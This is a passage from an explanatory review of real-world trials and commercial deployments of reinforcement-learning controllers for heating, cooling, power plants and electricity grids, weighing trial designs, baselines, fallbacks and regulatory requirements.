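(average outdoor temperature ÷ that day's temperature) × (average sunshine ÷ that day's sunshine)

The formula reduces the violations counted on hot, sunny days, but it assumes that violations grow in proportion to sunshine. On a day of average temperature with half the usual sunshine, it doubles the count, whatever caused the violations. Because there are only six days of data for the rule, one cloudy day with a warm office could noticeably change the result.

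The cooling system also changed during the trial. The water was colder from late July, and the available cooling rose from about 600 to 750 watts. The first learned controller reduced violations by 69% and cooling by 9% with the weaker system. A second learned controller, running with the stronger system, reduced violations by 68% but used more cooling. The rule never ran with the stronger system, so the first result is the fairer comparison.

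In simulation, the learned controller had reduced violations by only 20% to 26% compared with the three rules. Its advantage on the real system was more than twice as large as predicted, the opposite of what happened in Darmstadt. The short baseline period is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers didn't test their predictive controller in the real office, although in simulation an ideal version with perfect forecasts had matched the learned controller's temperatures with considerably less energy.

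### A live service for the electricity grid

The live trial closest to power-grid control is a demand-response project, in which customers change their electricity use to help balance supply and demand. In *Real-World Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Coordination*, Gokhale, Tiben and colleagues (2023) adjusted the heating of eight apartments over four weeks so that their combined power use followed a test signal.

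A learned program ranked the apartments by how much a change in heating would alter their energy use over the day. A conventional feedback controller then switched heating on or off each minute, starting with the apartments that would be least affected. It overrode any action that would move a room more than 1 °C from its set temperature.

The researchers sent the group a 40-minute signal twice a day for ten days. The median response followed the signal's general pattern but fell short, especially at the second peak. The researchers attributed the shortfall to having only eight apartments. The feedback controller would have pushed the total towards the target with any reasonable ranking, so the tracking result does not show what the learned part contributed.

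Gokhale and colleagues conclude that the learned ranking was better than a random one, but they did not test a random ranking. Their evidence is that the learned ranking made sense for two apartments they inspected. With about 20 events available, they could have used the learned ranking for half and a random one for the rest.

Controlling the network itself carries greater risks. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) warns that most learned methods for controlling voltage on local networks have no explicit safety mechanism during training, which can lead to unsafe voltages and strain on equipment in real use. The apartments were a much safer place to start because the worst likely result was a slightly cold room.

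### What each design supports

| Trial | Sites | Order of the controllers | Time under the learned controller | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lademann and colleagues | 1 heating network | Separate runs with the same demand | 3 days | Rules take over outside a temperature range |
| Luo and colleagues | 2 cooling plants | Alternate days | About half of three months at each site | Automatic and manual return to the rules |
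| Mulayim and colleagues | 1 house | Learned controller two years after the baseline | 23 usable days | Heat pump keeps its own low-level control |
| Silvestri and colleagues | 1 office room | Rule first, learned controllers afterwards | About seven weeks, minus excluded days | Default control returns after a fault or lost connection |
| Gokhale and colleagues | 8 apartments | No comparison of rankings | 10 days of test signals | Override within 1 °C of the set temperature |

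Alternating the two controllers supports the strongest claims about average performance, because slow changes in weather, equipment and occupancy affect both. It suits systems where the effects of earlier control decisions fade quickly. If one controller fills a storage tank on Monday for use on Tuesday, and the controllers switch daily, the other controller gets the benefit. Such a plant needs longer turns, perhaps a week each, and therefore a much longer trial.

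Matching periods by weather and load makes any trial design fairer, but it only accounts for the conditions that researchers measured. A matched before-and-after trial is still not equivalent to one that alternates between controllers. On the heating network in Darmstadt, the researchers could replay the same demand, so they could have repeated the three-day test several times and swapped the order of the controllers. This would have shown how much the starting temperatures affected the results.

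The trials at the two cooling plants are also the only direct evidence here that one method can beat the existing controller at more than one site. But the same team adapted the controller to both plants, and two sites are too few to estimate how much savings vary between buildings. The other trials support narrower claims about one network, one house and one room.

### Why these trials cannot measure rare failures

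By the same calculation as for simulated attacks, a controller that runs for three days without trouble could still fail on as many as 63% of days. The learned controller ran for roughly 90 days in total at the two cooling plants. Even if none of those days had included a serious failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3.3%, or about one day a month. That limit applies only to conditions like those in the trial, and a trial in mild weather includes few of the hot days when a cooling plant has the least spare capacity.

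Excluding days to make averages more accurate can also remove failures from the record. Silvestri and colleagues excluded days with at least 2.5 hours of lost connection, and Mulayim and colleagues kept only 23 days of a month-long test after excluding those with communication problems or too little operation. These exclusions make sense for measuring energy savings, but an operator assessing reliability needs the excluded days, because a controller that loses its connection is no longer controlling the system. According to Mulayim and colleagues, controller failures in an earlier comparison in a commercial test building often came from communication errors rather than from the algorithms.

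Fallback rules also hide failures by stopping them before they do any damage. The useful measure is therefore how often the fallback took over, for how long and why, with the same figures for the incumbent where possible. None of these studies reports this in full. Frequent interventions would reveal a weak controller long before a serious accident did, so even a three-month trial could provide useful evidence.

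A fallback is also easier to build for heating and cooling than for a power grid. A building warms up slowly, so the existing controller usually has time to recover, whereas an overloaded line may disconnect within minutes. The existing controller would also take over a grid whose topology the learned controller had changed, possibly to a layout its rules and staff had never handled. A live grid trial would have to test that handover, including during an overload.

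## Reports from deployed systems and what operators require

Some companies say they already use learned controllers in regular operation, and their reports cover larger plants and longer periods than the research trials. In several cases, though, the software only advises a human operator or doesn't use reinforcement learning at all, which limits the reports' value as evidence that reinforcement-learning controllers are reliable.

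| System | Who reports it | What it controls | Acts or advises | Comparison | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2016 | Google and DeepMind | Cooling | Advises | Same site with the advice switched off | Not by Google's description |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Google and DeepMind | Cooling | Acts | The period before AI control | Not by Google's description |
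| DeepThermal, four Chinese coal plants | Its developers | Combustion | Advises | Efficiency at the start of each test | Yes |
| Gas turbines in Dubai | The owner and Siemens Energy | Power output and combustion | Acts | None given | In one of two modules |
| Jiangsu grid, China | Its developers | Voltage and power losses | Unclear | Numerical studies on grid snapshots | Yes |
| GridOptions, Netherlands | The grid operator TenneT | Substation switching | Advises | No switching, and the operators' own plans | No |

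### Data-centre cooling at Google

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on a data centre's sensor records. The networks predicted how a change of settings would affect power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommending settings that would break an operating limit.

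The 40% cut applies only to cooling. Evans and Gao equate it with a 15% cut in overhead, which is all electricity not used by the computers. At a site where overhead adds 12% to the computers' use, this would lower total electricity use by about 1.6%. The published evidence is a graph of one "typical day" with the recommendations switched on and then off. Switching them off gives a better comparison than most deployment reports contain, but a single chosen day can't show how often the system helped.

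By 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had complained that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort. The reported saving, measured against the period before AI control, grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Cooling efficiency depends on the weather and the load, and the post mentions no correction for either. One operator praised the system for using winter conditions to produce colder water. A calibrated rule that lowered the water temperature in cold weather might have achieved part of the saving.

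Neither post mentions reinforcement learning, although *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the system as an example of it. The posts describe a search for the settings with the lowest predicted energy use, much like the method in the later cooling trials with Trane. They cover only 2016 and 2018, so they do not show how Google cools its data centres now.

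### Combustion advice in four coal plants

DeepThermal is a clearer case of reinforcement learning. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) name four Chinese coal plants where the system recommends settings for fuel, air valves and other equipment. They estimate that raising efficiency by half a per cent in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

The developers could not let a program experiment on a boiler, so they trained it offline, using one to two years of operating records. They first used the records to build a simulator, then trained the controller on a mixture of real and simulated data. They discarded a simulated step if small changes to its inputs changed the prediction a lot. They also reduced the reward r for steps unlike those in the records:

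adjusted reward = r ÷ (1 + κ × max(0, l − p))

Here p estimates how common similar conditions and actions are in the records, l is a threshold, and κ sets the size of the penalty. The formula steers the controller towards actions operators have already tried.

The published tests lasted one to two hours each. Operators followed the recommendations, and peak efficiency in each test was 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above the starting value. Using the peak exaggerates the gain. If efficiency only fluctuated at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would exceed the first by about 0.46 points on average. Real readings are not independent, and in one test the exhaust gas also cooled by more than 8 °C, so the improvement is probably not all noise. But operators may also have paid more attention to efficiency during the tests. The developers could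 have checked this by asking operators to spend an hour improving efficiency without the recommendations.

Zhan and colleagues say they tested the system at all four plants, but they give results for only two, and the tests they give dates for took place in July 2020. They compared their algorithm with other learning methods only on simulated robots, so the results don't show whether a conventional optimiser would have given the operators equally good advice.

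### Gas turbines in Dubai

*Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026), from the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), describes "real-time, autonomous control" of 14 DEWA turbines. DEWA reports that the controller adds 28.9 megawatts of capacity, or about 2 megawatts per turbine, and saves 8.7 million dirhams a year in operating costs.

The extra capacity seems to come mainly from a physical model. Siemens Energy developed the controller with DEWA, and a Siemens Energy executive describes its two modules in Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*. The first uses a simulation with live measurements to estimate the firing temperature, which is too high for any available sensor to measure, and recovers power that the turbine has lost with age. The second uses reinforcement learning to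 reduce emissions and keep combustion stable. A test of the reinforcement learning would therefore compare emissions and stability with the second module on and off while the first keeps running.

The same account suggests that manual correction is a good baseline for the extra capacity. Before the project, specialists worked out the corrections for ageing by hand, which took a lot of effort but gave excellent results. If DEWA compared the new controller with uncorrected turbines, its figure includes capacity that the specialists could also have recovered.

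Earlier forecasts are hard to check against the results. A 2019 press release carried by Zawya predicted savings of 17 million dirhams a year at one of the site's power stations. The 2026 figure is about half that, but it covers turbines across the whole site, and DEWA counts 39 million dirhams of avoided capital spending separately. Dubai Media Office's *DEWA and Siemens Energy launch phase two of AI Plant Intelligent Controller* reports that DEWA is expanding a related controller for whole power blocks. The expansion is some evidence that DEWA is satisfied and that the technology causes no intolerable problems, but it doesn't show how often staff have to intervene.

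### Advice in grid control rooms

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* makes the most direct claim of reinforcement learning in a grid control centre. It describes a prototype in Jiangsu that exchanges data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and calculates voltage adjustments in under 20 milliseconds. The supporting evidence comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which predict the effects of adjustments but don't measure the effects of any that were carried out.

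GridOptions gives advice at TenneT without reinforcement learning. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how it plans the next day's switching for nine substations:

1. It calculates approximate line flows for every permitted topology at each time step, including the flows after a single failure.
2. It keeps the topologies that stay within limits for longest.
3. It assigns costs to line loading and switching, then finds the cheapest sequence of topologies for the day. It repeats this with different weights on the costs.
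4. It selects 20 to 30 varied plans and checks them with the accurate grid software.
5. An operator chooses one.

TenneT required a comparison with plans that its operators already knew, and Viebahn and colleagues report a significant improvement over both those plans and no switching. De Jong and colleagues report that even simple strategies from the tool reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%. Because operators can wait an hour for the result, a learned controller would gain little there from deciding in milliseconds and would have to find better plans.

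Other grid projects also emphasise advice to operators. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), who include researchers from RTE and TenneT, propose AI as a decision-support tool. LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, describes an assistant called AINETUS whose learned agents suggest switching and redispatch. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one of the two grid use cases behind AINETUS was moving the assistant from simulation to real operation. LF Energy's summit programme (2026) describes another learned tool that proposes switching after a line fails, but it was trained on a test network. The German project *InnOpTEM* also treats its switching methods, one of which uses reinforcement learning, mainly as decision support.

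*Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's system operator, NESO, found topology tools in use at 13 grid operators, but only in test environments or for limited control-room support. Only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning. At the two operators in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), staff still choose topologies by experience and expert judgement. Neither the do-nothing baseline nor greedy search is a good substitute for the skilled person with a grid model who makes the decisions in such a control room.

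### Why a good record can hide a poor controller

Every deployment that Su and colleagues list was a success, with reported savings of 9% to 54% in the cooling projects. Companies have little reason to publicise a controller they switched off, so the list can't show what share of installations succeed. The university researchers in Darmstadt, by contrast, published a live trial in which their controller performed worse than the existing rules.

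Installing a learned controller often coincides with other improvements. For the building with the 54% saving, Su and colleagues describe an energy survey and interviews with facility managers about known problems before the learned controller took over. Fixing those problems might have saved money under the old rules too. A comparison with the previous year would combine any savings from the repairs with those from the new controller. Alternating between the old rules and the learned controller after the repairs would separate the two.

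The most serious problem for judging reliability is the fallback. In Google's 2018 system, a local controller checked every command against its own limits, and staff could return to the site's rules at any time. Suppose a learned controller issues a dangerous command on a share p of days, and the fallback misses a share m of those commands. The whole system then fails on

p × m

of days. If p is 5% and m is 1%, the site has one failure in about five and a half years. Without the fallback it would have one every 20 days.

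A year without failures puts a 95% upper limit of about 0.8% on p × m, if the days are independent. That record is therefore consistent with a learned controller that issues a dangerous command every day, as long as the fallback misses fewer than about 0.8% of them. The formula also assumes that m is the same for all dangerous commands. A faulty sensor could give both the controller and the fallback wrong readings, which would make m much higher when the controller is least reliable.

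Human operators have the same effect on advisory systems. If they reject the worst suggestions, the plant's record reflects their judgement as well as the software's. Google's posts, DEWA's announcement and the DeepThermal paper don't report how many suggestions staff rejected or how often a fallback took over.

Operators have good reason to install fallbacks, and their customers care about the safety of the whole system. But a good record with a fallback in place does not justify weakening the fallback or using the controller at a site without one.

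### What operators and regulators ask for

Grid operators still want people to make the decisions. Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the US grid operator PJM, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that operators' discretion is more important than ever. The European research project AI4REALNET (2026) also says that humans remain accountable. Britain's grid operator, NESO, wants tools whose decisions staff can audit.

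Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report more specific demands in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, a study with staff from ISO New England. Operators there asked whether a learned controller could cope with errors in its grid model, lost lines and situations absent from its training. They also wanted it to adjust as little equipment as possible.

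The researchers tested these points in simulation. On a 200-bus grid, controllers still corrected the voltage after training on models with errors of up to 20% in the lines' electrical properties. On New England's own model, a controller fixed every voltage problem in 5,000 scenarios with new outages. But those scenarios included only ten different outage cases, and the study has no comparison with the operator's existing voltage control. With no reward for leaving equipment alone, a controller moved all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. Adding such a reward reduced the number of moves.

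Safety standards also limit when a controller may run. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that calls for developers to define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it leaves them and switch to a safe fallback. For a grid controller, these conditions might include a list of topologies, a range of demand and a minimum measurement quality. Existing grid rules would still apply. For example, NERC, the North American reliability body, requires transmission operators to assess their system at least every 30 minutes, whatever software they use.

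Su and colleagues expect regulators to demand strong theoretical guarantees, thorough validation and interpretable decisions. They consider reinforcement learning unsuitable for protection relays, which must respond to any fault within milliseconds, and for core dispatch, where optimisation gives firmer guarantees.

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that in September 2026 New York's regulator gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list all their AI systems and disclose their procedures for managing them. The regulator's definition of AI includes software that only makes recommendations.

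The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy and how they measured it, and must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If the system keeps learning after deployment, they must also limit the risk that its outputs distort its later learning.

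The EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require a comparison with a baseline. It also lets providers achieve robustness through backup plans, so a compliant system could still contain an unreliable learned controller. Some controllers, such as software that only lowers a cooling bill, may not count as safety components and so may fall outside these duties. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems, such as water-pressure monitors, that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

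A 2026 amendment delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. For most grid controllers, the relevant date is therefore 2 December 2027.

### From replay to limited control

Su and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk systems such as buildings and microgrids, then moving to regional grids and finally to critical functions. At each site, an operator can also increase the controller's authority in stages.

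**Offline replay** tests a controller on recorded days from the operator's system. The controller receives only what staff knew at the time, and a grid model calculates the results of its actions. The comparison should include the staff's recorded decisions, greedy search and a calibrated rule, all with the same forecasts. Replay can quickly cover the worst days of a decade and show whether skill on a test grid carries over to the operator's grid. It can't reveal errors in the grid model, because the same model judges every action. Replay is less useful for a plant without a good model, since the records contain only the results of settings that staff chose.

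**Shadow running** connects the controller to live data but not to the equipment. It reveals missing measurements, delays and commands that would break a limit. The baseline is what the incumbent does at the same moment, and a simple rule can also run in shadow. This stage can't show how the controller's mistakes would build up. If the controller would have emptied a storage tank by noon, the real tank is still as full as the incumbent left it, and the controller chooses its next command from that level.

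In the **advice** stage, the controller suggests actions and staff carry out the ones they accept. Operators should compare the results with those of the same staff working without the tool, perhaps on alternate shifts, or with advice from a conventional search. They should record every suggestion, including rejected ones and the reasons. They can also learn at this stage whether the tool saves work, which Google's first version did not. Because staff filter the suggestions, good results don't yet justify letting the controller act alone.

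**Limited control** is the first stage that tests the full effect of the controller's decisions. On a grid, it might begin with a few substations and a list of layouts that staff have already approved, so that they can take over safely in any of them. The baseline is the incumbent controller, run under the same limits and fallback. The two controllers alternate, with each period long enough for the effects of earlier decisions to fade. Operators should count interventions for both and widen the limits only if the learned controller performs well without frequent intervention.

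Retraining restarts part of this process. DeepThermal's developers planned to update its network every few months, and each updated controller may behave differently in rare conditions. Replay and shadow running are easy enough to repeat before every update, with the previous version as an additional baseline.
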